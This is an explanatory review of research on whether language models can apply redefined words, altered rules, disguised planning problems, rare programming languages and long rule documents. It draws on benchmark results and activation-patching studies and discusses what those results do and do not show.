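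Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, had a conflict margin of 8.03 on this item. With "class" in place of "doctor", the margin was 16.78, and the average over the six neutral words was 16.64. The interference is 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61. The margins are natural logarithms, so "forest" was typically about 17 million times as probable as "hospital" in the neutral prompts, but only about 3,000 times as probable in the conflict prompt. The model answered correctly in both cases.

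This item shows an unusually large effect. Wang tested 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion weights on 176 words, each in four phrasings. Average interference ranged from 1.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. In other words, the old meaning typically made the right answer 4 to 15 times less probable relative to the distractor. The average was positive for every model, and it varied with the kind of redefinition:

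| Kind of redefinition | Example | Distractor | Average interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary new meaning | "doctor" means "forest" | hospital | 3.97 |
| Another sense, or a name | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 2.66 |
| Technical meaning | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 |
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 |

The second and third kinds hardly contradict ordinary usage, since Jaguar is a make of car and programmers talk about threads. Interference can therefore arise even when the prompt only selects a less common sense of a word. The figure for opposites may be lower partly because Wang asked for "a synonym of" the word in those items and "a word related to" it in the others.

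Interference also varied with how the prompt phrased the redefinition. It averaged 3.15 when the prompt presented the redefinition as the rule of a game and 1.75 when the prompt presented it as a term in a technical document.

Wang also measured how strongly each model preferred the distractor when the prompt contained no redefinition. A stronger preference was associated with more interference for every kind except opposites. This supports McKenzie and colleagues' explanation at the level of single words, although the effect is modest. After adjusting for other factors, each extra unit of preference on the same logarithmic scale was associated with only about 0.11 units more interference.

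### Why size seems to help in one test and hurt in the other

Wang's statistical model, which adjusts for features such as word frequency, found less interference in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. (An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow users' requests, while a base model has not.) This looks like the reverse of the Redefine result. The averages for the two families that Wang tested at two sizes suggest a more complicated pattern:

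| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base (1.5B and 7B) | 2.31 | 2.71 |
| Gemma-2 base (2B and 9B) | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned (1.5B and 7B) | 2.58 | 1.72 |
| Gemma-2 instruction-tuned (2B and 9B) | 2.56 | 1.31 |

Interference rose with size in the base models and fell with size in the instruction-tuned ones. The PaLM models that did worse on Redefine as they grew were also base models, so the two studies agree here. Four comparisons are too few to establish a rule, but instruction tuning may let larger models override a word's old meaning better than smaller ones do.

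Early instruction tuning did not reliably have this effect. On a related prize task, in which the model must repeat a sentence without correcting its mistakes, McKenzie and colleagues found that performance fell more steeply with size in the GPT-3 and Anthropic models with such training.

A model with less interference can also be less accurate, because accuracy depends only on whether the margin in the conflict prompt is above zero. That margin is the neutral margin minus interference. A model with a neutral margin of 16 and interference of 8 has a conflict margin of 8, so it answers correctly. A second model with a neutral margin of 1 and interference of 2 has a conflict margin of −1, so it answers wrongly despite having a quarter as much interference. A change in model size can therefore reduce both interference and accuracy if it reduces the neutral margin by more than it reduces interference.

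Redefine has no neutral version, so its scores can't show how much interference there is. Even a model with a near-perfect score could have a good deal of it. Wang's largest models have 9 billion weights, so their results can't show how much interference remains in GPT-6 Astra.

### Restoring the new meaning inside the network

In a second experiment, Wang looked for the places in the network where the lost margin could be restored. The method, activation patching, copies the network's internal numbers from one prompt to another, much as Davidson and colleagues did with attention heads. A typical item defines "small" as "big" and later asks for a synonym of "small", with "tiny" as the distractor. Wang ran the neutral version of each prompt and copied its numbers into the conflict version at three positions:

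- the word that the prompt defines ("small" in the definition)
- the new meaning ("big" in the definition)
- the word in the question (the later "small")

The result is a recovery score:

recovery = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole neutral margin. Patching all three positions gave average scores between 0.92 and 1.06 in the five models tested. Patching the best pair of positions at the same point in the network gave between 0.59 and 0.89. That pair was always the two occurrences of the familiar word, so patching "big" as well raised the score.

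The word "big" is in both prompts, and only the network's representation of it differs, because it follows "small" in one prompt and a neutral word in the other. When Wang took the numbers for this position from a different item, recovery fell in all 142 cases, and average recovery was below zero in every model. The score for the old answer, "tiny" in this example, still dropped, but the score for the new answer dropped much further. To follow a redefinition, a model therefore has to keep the new answer available as well as suppress the familiar one.

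However, the replacement numbers mostly came from items with a different new meaning. They may have replaced "big" with something like "cold", which could be expected to ruin the answer. Wang acknowledges that a better test would take the numbers from another item with the same new meaning. Patching the two occurrences of the familiar word has a similar problem. In three of the five models, the best point to patch was layer 2 or 3, and patching that early in the network is close to changing the words of the prompt.

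The patching experiment covers only models with 1 to 2 billion weights, because Wang's software loaded these reliably and the computation was manageable. It tests only opposites, in the game phrasing, and only items that had already shown interference. Opposites are the only kind of redefinition for which a stronger prior preference did not predict more interference, so the patching results don't explain why strong prior meanings interfere more with the other kinds.

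### Redefined gates and operators

Exam questions and hardware manuals sometimes give a standard symbol a special meaning for a single problem. For *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 short questions about digital logic and put each one to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the questions test other things, such as whether the model notices missing information. On the questions that redefined a symbol, the error rates were 14.3% for Claude and ChatGPT and 28.6% for Gemini. These percentages imply only seven such questions, with one mistake each for Claude and ChatGPT and two for Gemini.

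One example uses Boolean algebra, in which letters stand for true or false. Normally AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". The prompt defines AB as A + B and asks the model to simplify AB + A′B. Under this definition the expression becomes (A + B) + (A′ + B), which is always true because either A or A′ must be true. Claude applied the definition, but ChatGPT and Gemini answered B, which is the result under the usual meaning of AB.

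Claude made a different kind of mistake. A prompt stated that a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. That describes an AND gate, whereas a NAND gate normally outputs 0 in exactly that case. Claude rejected the statement and used the standard behaviour. Thota and colleagues count this as a failure to follow a definition, but that is debatable. Someone who writes such a sentence may be giving the term a new meaning, or may have confused the two gates and would want to be corrected. A definition of a "plest gate" avoids this ambiguity because the term has no usual meaning to contradict.

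With seven questions, one answer changes a model's score by 14 points. Thota and colleagues' tables are also partly inconsistent, since Gemini's overall score of 80% implies six failures but the list of failures has eight. The study is good evidence that capable models could still make these mistakes on elementary problems, but weak evidence about how often they do.

### When the old meaning comes up again

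A model also has to keep applying a redefinition in the text that follows it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested this on one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 30 common words, which make 870 ordered pairs. They told the model to interpret one word as if it were another, gave it a sentence to complete, and recorded the probability of each of the two words coming next.

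If the prompt says to read "letter" as "mouse", for example, a model that applies this definition should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". Across all the word pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word from 18% to 2%.

Goworek and Dubossarsky then placed one more sentence between the redefinition and the sentence to complete, without any comment on it. Its effect depended on how it fitted the redefinition:

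| Redefinition | Sentence that follows | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | The model goes back to preferring "mouse" |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | "Mouse" becomes less likely, but "letter" gains little |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | The preference reverses, from "mouse" to "letter" |

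The second row matters most in practice because the added sentence is ordinary English. The same sentences had almost no effect in prompts without a redefinition, so they worked by undoing the redefinition.

The reversals also occurred when the prompt said the redefinition held for the rest of the conversation. When that wording was tested on 56 pairs, the ordinary sentence in the second row raised the natural word by 30 to 34 percentage points and lowered the substitute by 28 or 29.

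The test may exaggerate how fragile a redefinition is. Strictly, an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" covers how to interpret the word, not which word to write, so a model that understood it perfectly could still complete the sentence with "mouse". Goworek and Dubossarsky recognise this, and also point out that the model had no chance to reason before answering. Their results come from a single model that is far behind the best of 2026, and do not show whether a stronger one would keep to the redefinition.

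They still give writers a good reason to be consistent. If a document redefines a familiar word, it should not also use that word in its ordinary sense, but this is hard to avoid in a long text. An invented word prevents this problem because it has no ordinary sense.

### Inventing a word or reusing one

Wu and Xiao compared the two options directly. They made up a vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group, partly from common words with new meanings and partly from invented words, and added some words in their usual meaning for comparison. They then had models answer multiple-choice questions with four options each. Without the definitions, the models made these errors:

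| Model | Redefined common words | Invented words | Words in their usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.2% | 25.3% | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.5% | 12.7% | 4.2% |

GPT-6 Astra was wrong almost three times as often on redefined words as on invented ones. This seems to be because a model can work out an invented word's meaning from the surrounding text, but already associates a familiar word with its usual meaning, which is wrong under the new definition.

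Errors on redefined words were also harder to detect. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash each question ten more times and took the most common answer. After this, 65% of its original errors on redefined words remained, compared with 43% for words used in their usual meaning. On redefined words, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. Asking the same model again or asking how sure it is therefore won't reliably reveal that it failed to apply a definition.

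With a short definition in the prompt, the overall error rate fell from 28.5% to 2.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 18.2% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Rates this low leave little room for the two kinds of word to differ. The definition has to come from the source. When DeepSeek V4 Flash instead wrote its own explanation of each term from general knowledge of the field, its accuracy rose only from 70% to 71%.

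Results were more mixed on real contracts, where supplying the contract's own definitions corrected 163 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 320 errors but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract that the model did not see. The questions and their answers may also be unreliable, because a model wrote both. When two models checked 20 of the questions, both supported the given answer on only 13.

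The choice between a new word and an old one probably matters little for a strong model that has the definition in its prompt. It matters more for weaker models, and for any text that might reach a model without its definition. But a reader who knows the usual meaning of "trademark" already understands most of what the contract means by it, and a made-up term would lose that advantage. Reusing a word makes sense when the new meaning is close to the old one and the definition will always accompany it. An invented word is safer when the meanings conflict, or when someone may later quote a passage without the definition.

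## Working inside an unfamiliar formal system or language

A *formal system* is a set of symbols with explicit rules for combining or transforming them, such as a game, a programming language or a logic. Working inside one can take hundreds of steps, whereas using a redefined word usually takes a single substitution. At each step the model has to find a rule that applies, apply it exactly, and record the result accurately, because the next step starts from that result.

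Small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps without error is pⁿ. If p is 0.99, that chance is 93% for 7 steps, 70% for 36 and 37% for 100. A model can interpret every rule correctly and still fail most long problems, so a low score on them is poor evidence that it misinterpreted the rules.

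### A puzzle with four rules

In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin posted a puzzle called A::B on Twitter and said that GPTs, the type of model behind ChatGPT, would never solve it. The system has four tokens, `A#`, `#A`, `B#` and `#B`, and a program is a row of them. Whenever two neighbours have their # signs facing each other, the solver rewrites the pair:

| Pair | Replacement |
|---|---|
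| `A# #A` | nothing |
| `A# #B` | `#B A#` |
| `B# #A` | `#A B#` |
| `B# #B` | nothing |

Taelin's post asked for the result of `A# B# B# #A B# #A #B`. Here is one way to get it, with square brackets around the pair that changes next:

```
A#  B# [B# #A] B# #A #B
A# [B#  #A] B# B# #A #B
[A# #A] B#  B# B# #A #B
B#  B# [B# #A] #B
B#  B#  #A [B# #B]
B# [B#  #A]
[B# #A] B#
#A  B#  B#
```

The order of the steps doesn't matter, because each token has a # on only one side and so can never belong to two facing pairs at once. A solver can still go wrong by rewriting neighbours that only look like a pair, such as `B# B#` in the first line, where each token has its # on the same side. A commenter on Taelin's page reported that Mixtral, an open model, often rewrote pairs of this kind. The solver also has to copy the row seven times without dropping a token.

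A solver can find the answer without doing the rewriting. A-tokens and B-tokens pass through each other unchanged, so `A#` and `#A` behave like an opening and a closing bracket, and `B#` and `#B` like a second kind of bracket. The solver can cancel the matching brackets, then write the leftover closing ones on the left and the leftover opening ones on the right, which gives `#A B# B#`. A correct final answer therefore does not prove that a model carried out the derivation.

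In the original post, preserved on the Manifold prediction market page *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, Taelin claimed that most children could learn to solve the puzzle in a minute and that the models' failure showed they could not reason outside their training set. In *A::B Prompting Challenge*, Taelin then offered $10,000 for a prompt that would get any public GPT-type model to solve random 12-token programs at least 90% of the time, without running code or fine-tuning. By this time Taelin had withdrawn the claim for 7-token programs, since there are only about 16,000 of them.

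According to xAGI Labs' *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, success rates rose from about 10% to over 90% within 48 hours, and Taelin declared the challenge beaten.

The successful prompts were long, though. The contest allowed up to 8,000 tokens of instructions and examples. In the run that won a side prize for low cost, a Claude 3 model read about 9,000 tokens for each puzzle, although the system's rules fit in four lines. So the contest showed that a 2024 model could work inside the system with a great deal of guidance, but not that the definition alone was enough. Taelin still maintained a weaker claim, that GPTs would never manage 20-token programs, which take up to 100 steps, or long symbolic manipulation in general. Later results on planning problems count against the claim about long symbolic manipulation in general.

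### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

An experimenter can find out how much of a model's skill depends on the usual rules by changing one rule and leaving the rest of the task alone. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. Their clearest case is adding two-digit numbers in unusual bases. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. When 46 and 37 are added, the right column comes to thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so it leaves 4 and carries 1. The left column is then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 84. Someone who adds in base 10 by mistake will get 83.

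GPT-4 got these percentages right on 1,000 sums per base:

| Base | Answer without prompted reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning plus 16 worked examples | Naming the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

The last column shows the results of a check that Wu and colleagues added to test whether the model had understood the changed rule at all. They asked for the number that follows a given one. In base 9, for example, 40 follows 38. GPT-4 passed this check 90% of the time in base 9 but still got most of the sums wrong, so it understood the rule but could not reliably apply it.

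GPT-4 did worse in bases 9 and 11 than in bases 8 and 16, even though 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so those bases appear far more often in training text. Exposure in training apparently mattered more than similarity to base 10. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are not perfectly matched, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. These differences could explain a small gap, but hardly a fall from 100% to 23%.

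They also invented ThonPy, a programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Item 1 of the list [5, 8, 2] is therefore 8 in Python and 5 in ThonPy. When GPT-4 was asked to work out step by step what short programs return, it was right 73.5% of the time for Python and 24.8% for ThonPy, although it passed 90.9% of the simple checks on the new rule.

An odd result from Wu and colleagues supports the idea that exposure matters. When they had models place objects on a map, Google's PaLM-2 did better with north and south swapped (95%) than with the normal map (84%). They suggest the cause may be plotting software, some of which measures the vertical axis downwards.

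By 2025, addition in other number bases was no longer much of an obstacle for strong models. In a small test reported in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints newer models' attempts at 66 + 50 in base 7, which show two methods. Some of the written reasoning adds the digits directly in base 7, and some converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts back to 146. Conversion works well, but it requires an exact translation from the new system into one the model already knows.

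Small models still struggled with counterfactual rules in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025). The score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the problems relied on such rules, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

Agents that operate computers and robots show a milder form of it even in late 2026. *ICLWorld* (2026) gives agents a rule and checks whether they follow it. In the number game 2048, agents succeeded far more often when the rule was to maximise the score, as players normally try to do, than when it was to keep the largest tile in a corner, though the corner rule may be harder to satisfy. A second task gives stronger evidence because its unusual rule is trivial to apply. Agents had to label problems by difficulty, and they followed a rule based on the number of examples on the screen more often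 than one based on whether the problem's ID number was odd or even. In a control without the rules, three models succeeded in only a few of the computer tasks, each time because the obvious action happened to match the withheld rule.

### Planning problems with disguised names

Blocksworld is an old toy problem in AI research. A robot hand moves blocks on a table, one at a time, until they match a given arrangement. To pick up a block, the hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it. The prompt states all the rules of this kind, the model writes a list of moves, and a program checks the list by carrying out the moves.

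Mystery Blocksworld is a disguised version that keeps every rule but replaces the names. Picking up a block becomes "attack". A model may attack an object only if "province", "planet" and "harmony" hold, and afterwards "pain" holds. Changing the words turns any plan for one version into a plan for the other, and the two are the same problem to a conventional planning program.

Early models solved very few of the disguised Blocksworld problems. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 solved none of 600 and that its instruction-tuned version solved 7. In *PlanBench* (2022), GPT-4 solved 26 with misleading names and 12 with random strings. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested the leading models of the next two years. The best ordinary model on the original problems, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of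 them, but no ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues included the translation back into Blocksworld in the prompt, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems, compared with about 35% of the originals.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, later solved 97.8% of the original problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings as names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports almost the same drop, from 94% to 52%, when the names were changed in a second kind of problem that has more possible moves at each step.

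Surprisingly, random strings were harder than misleading words for both GPT-4 and o1-preview. On Wu and Xiao's trading-desk questions, by contrast, there were far fewer errors with invented words than with redefined ones. The o1-preview comparison is hard to interpret because the random-string problems used formal notation instead of English sentences, and the misleading version had been public for some time, so it could have been in the training data. Wu and Xiao's result came from questions asked without the definitions, where a familiar word can lead to a wrong guess. It is less clear that real words cause more errors than random strings when the prompt includes all the rules.

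The most useful recent figures are from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, then made a disguised version of the set by replacing every name with a random string. One of the domains was Blocksworld, with up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models had no tools.

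| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with random names | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234, so Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched a program built for the job, even though every name in its definitions was a meaningless string. It used far more computation than the planner, and it reasoned for longer on the disguised problems than on the originals, sometimes up to its limit of about 65,000 tokens. Unfamiliar names now seem to increase the work a strong model does more than they reduce its accuracy.

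Gemini 3.1 Pro was partly recognising old problems under new names. Corrêa and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but never identified the other four. If its performance depended mostly on recognition, the new names should have caused much heavier losses in the unrecognised domains. Instead, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones. This is some of the best evidence available that a model can work inside a system whose terms mean nothing to it. It is not quite evidence that a model can work inside a new kind of system, because all eight domains are standard in planning research.

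The plans are also relevant to Taelin's remaining claim. Several had more than 200 steps, each of which had to be legal given all the steps before it, and GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. By the simple formula above, a plan that long would require an error rate per step well under one in a thousand, unless the model caught its mistakes.

The effect of the names is visible in a weaker model. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless tokens. The model solved 27 problems with the original names, 19 with half replaced and 16 with all replaced. It attempted every problem, and the additional failures were moves that the checking program could not read or whose conditions did not hold. These are failures to apply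 a rule exactly or to keep track of the blocks. The model's 40% score on fully renamed problems is far higher than the under 5% that Valmeekam and colleagues found for similar models, but the problems were easier. Half of the problems in the pool they came from needed four moves or fewer.

### Invented rules and rarely used programming languages

KOR-Bench tests rules that are further from what models already know than planning domains and number bases, which are familiar to them in some form. Besides the 25 rules for new operators, Ma and colleagues wrote 25 each for logic, ciphers, puzzles and counterfactual stories. On the benchmark's release in 2024, o1-preview answered 72.9% of the questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59.0% and GPT-4o 58.0%. Even models that did not reason at length could therefore apply a single rule, stated in a few lines, more often than not. These percentages depend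 on the selection of questions, since Ma and colleagues used language models to filter the questions by difficulty. CL-bench places invented rule systems inside long documents, which makes them considerably harder to use.

A new programming language is more demanding, because the model has to build a program from the rules rather than just use them to evaluate one. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list, and asked five models from 2025 and early 2026 to solve them in five languages that almost nobody uses. One of these, Brainfuck, has eight one-character commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing their contents. The fragment `[->+<]` adds the current cell to the next one. While the current cell is not zero, it subtracts one, moves right, adds one and moves back.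 Anything more complicated than addition needs long chains of such fragments.

The prompt contained the language's documentation. In Python and JavaScript, the top models solved all 80 problems. In the five rare languages, no model scored above 6.2% with the documentation alone. The highest score under any condition was 11.2%, or nine problems, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, where it had up to five attempts and saw the error messages after each. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, whose programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Adding three solved examples to the documentation raised the average score by 0.8 percentage points.

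Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse mainly to the models' unfamiliarity with these languages. They counted 684,596 public GitHub projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, in which programs take the form of a play. But the scores do not follow rarity very closely. Befunge-98 has only 86 projects, and the models did better in it than in Brainfuck. The inventors of these languages also made them awkward on purpose, so even an experienced programmer with the same documentation would find the problems much harder than in Python. Without human scores for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the gap is due to the languages being new to the models and how much to their being hard to use.

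Sharma and Chopra cite earlier work on an easier case, a condensed relative of Python called Pyth, in which solved examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. When the new language resembles a known one, examples seem to help the model identify which parts of its existing knowledge to reuse. A model's knowledge of Python corresponds less directly to Brainfuck programs.

### Translating a language from one grammar book

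Human languages also have rules, though with many exceptions, and linguists write them down. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred sentences with English translations, then asked them to translate new sentences.

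The researchers scored the translations from 0 to 100 using chrF, which compares short runs of characters in a translation with those in a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Most models in 2023 could not process the whole book at once, so they worked from excerpts.

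Gemini 1.5 Pro could read far longer prompts, and in 2024 Google put the entire grammar, the word list and the sentences into one. Google reported in the Gemini 1.5 technical report that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person had. Many readers took this to show that a model could learn a language from a description of its rules.

A grammar book explains a language's rules in prose and illustrates them with example sentences, each with a translation. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock and colleagues gave models the whole book, only its translated examples, or only the rest, and found that almost all the improvement in translation came from the examples. The results were much the same for Nepali and Guarani.

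Individual translations show how this happens. For one sentence, the model correctly produced "two" and the plural "are" when given only the book's examples, but not when given the whole book. For another, it produced a mostly correct "coconut leaves" from the examples alone, but left the Kalamang word "walorkawat" untranslated when given the book without its examples. Both the whole book and the examples alone could also mislead the model. With either prompt, it translated a Kalamang pronoun that covers both "he" and "she" as "He/She", as a grammar book would, and lost marks.

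The result is weaker evidence against explanations than it may appear. Translating a short sentence mostly requires knowing the words, which the example sentences can supply. An overlap score also rewards correct vocabulary and barely penalizes a wrong ending. When Aycock and colleagues tested models on grammatical tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed, a compact summary of the language's grammatical features gave leading results. Nobody on the team spoke Kalamang, so they could judge the quality of translations into it only by the score.

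Examples also helped unevenly in the other experiments. Sixteen worked sums raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. GPT-4 had already learned what base 9 was but not the procedure for adding in it, and each worked sum showed that procedure in full. Three sample programs in a rare language helped very little, because the next problem required a completely different program. In Lepori and colleagues' grid experiments, a plain list of coordinates worked better than a long demonstration from which the model had to infer the layout.

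Stated rules and worked examples seem to help in different ways. The rules determine what is correct, including in cases that no example covers. The examples show how to reach an answer, and they help most when the next problem needs the same steps. A prompt that introduces a new system should probably give the exact rules and then a few problems worked with every intermediate state written out, as in the A::B derivation above. Prose about the rules can be shortened first. These conclusions are inferred from separate experiments, and a single study that varied rules and worked examples together across several systems would be much better evidence.

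### When nobody states the rules

Some tests withhold the rules, so the model has to discover them by trying things out. One of these, *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also measured what happens when the experimenter then tells the model the rules. In its puzzles, a player draws a path across a grid, and hidden rules determine which paths count. The score for each solved level is the square of the ratio of the number of actions people needed to the number the model needed, so a model that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit.

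Claude Opus 5 scored 59.9 on the first five levels of eight games when the rules were hidden. With the rules in the prompt, it scored 97.8 and solved every one of those levels in all 40 runs. Adding the rules raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, only from 8.0 to 10.1. Opus 5's difficulty was almost entirely in finding the rules, while Qwen3.8-27B could not use them even when they were provided. Four of the eight games use rules from a published video game, so Opus 5 may have seen some of them in training, but the other four use rules generated for the test.

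The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) presented it as the only general test for AI agents that still left plenty of room for improvement. At that time, people could solve all of its games, and leading models scored under 1%. Some months later, the record was still about 1.5%, set by Claude Opus 4.8, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

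ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from near zero to well over two thirds in eight months, which is a reason to be careful with the other numbers here. The EsoLang-Bench scores of 0 to 11% also date from March 2026 and come from GPT-5.4 and models of the same age or older, so they may be as outdated as the first ARC-AGI-3 scores. The base-9 and Mystery Blocksworld failures of 2023 are certainly outdated.

However, progress on one test doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. Developers can train for a well-known benchmark, and the ARC-AGI-3 paper warns that this happened with earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. Ning and colleagues built their puzzles with the same software as ARC-AGI-3 and kept 17 games private. In September 2026, the best of 18 models solved 24% of the private levels. The 18 included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the direct predecessors of the two models that did so well in November. Only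 testing the newer models on the private games would show how much of the improvement extends to rules that no developer has seen.

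## Learning new rules from long documents

The rules of the A::B puzzle fit in four lines, but workplace rules usually come in documents of many pages that mix them with background, examples and exceptions and don't mark which lines matter for a particular question. CL-bench tests whether models can work from documents like these.

For this test, Dou and colleagues had domain experts write 500 contexts, each a document or set of documents, and 1,899 accompanying tasks. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to write. The average prompt is about 10,400 tokens long, and the longest is 65,000. The experts invented their material, altered real sources, or chose texts too obscure or recent for training data to cover well. About half the tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

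The experts also wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task, with 16.6 items on average and as many as 114. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and a task counts as solved only if the answer passes every item. One task provides a manual for controlling delivery drones. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind, and tells the model to use a command that isn't in the manual to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use the command, but the safe alternative it wrote left out the manual's function for requesting airspace, the drone's number and the destination. The answer passed only two of the four items, so the task counted as a failure.

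GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models tested, solving 23.7% of the tasks against an average of 17.2%. It solved only 0.9% without the documents, so nearly all of its score must come from reading them. Dou and colleagues did not test people, so the study has no human score for comparison. Annotators checked 100 of the gradings and agreed with more than 90%. The remaining errors could still matter, because wrongly marking one item as failed causes the whole task to be marked as failed.

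### Where models do better and worse

Scores varied widely even among contexts that set out a system of rules. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory texts, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. On mathematical formalisms, most models solved less than 15%.

Models did much worse on CL-bench's legal advisory tasks, which require weighing evidence and judging a complicated situation, than on its regulatory tasks, so they are not simply better at law than at mathematics. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max, the gap between the two kinds of legal task was more than 25 percentage points. Dou and colleagues point out that the regulatory texts resemble reference manuals, so the model mostly has to find the right provision and apply it. A mathematical formalism often requires the model to construct something, such as a proof, and errors can then build up from step to step, as they do in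 small formal systems. This probably explains part of the difference between the regulatory and mathematical scores, but the raw scores aren't adjusted for checklist length or document length.

Most models solved roughly 25 to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5 to 10% of tasks with contexts over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, solving 16.2% of tasks. The tasks differ between long and short documents, so some of the decline may come from harder questions.

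More reasoning improved scores only modestly. GPT-5.1 rose from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort, and the largest gain, for Moonshot's Kimi K2, was 5.7 points. Gains tended to be larger on long documents. In several subcategories, GPT-5.2 scored the same or worse with more reasoning, and its overall score at high effort was 18.1%, well below GPT-5.1's.

Scores on CL-bench have risen slowly since. According to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI benchmarks, GPT-5.4 took the lead in May 2026 with 27.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was eighth of 36 models with 20.8%. These models are several generations behind the best of late 2026. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* lists newer models' scores on related tests. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3% on a test of following a 100-page company handbook, and GPT-6 Astra leads with 70.8% on a test where models must infer some of the constraints from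 context. The tasks and scoring differ, so neither score shows how these models would do on CL-bench.

### What all-or-nothing scoring hides

A score of 23.7% could mean that models rarely understand the documents, or that they get most things right but miss at least one item on a long checklist. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the individual items. In the paper's runs, GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort solved 22.6% of the tasks but passed 76.0% of the items.

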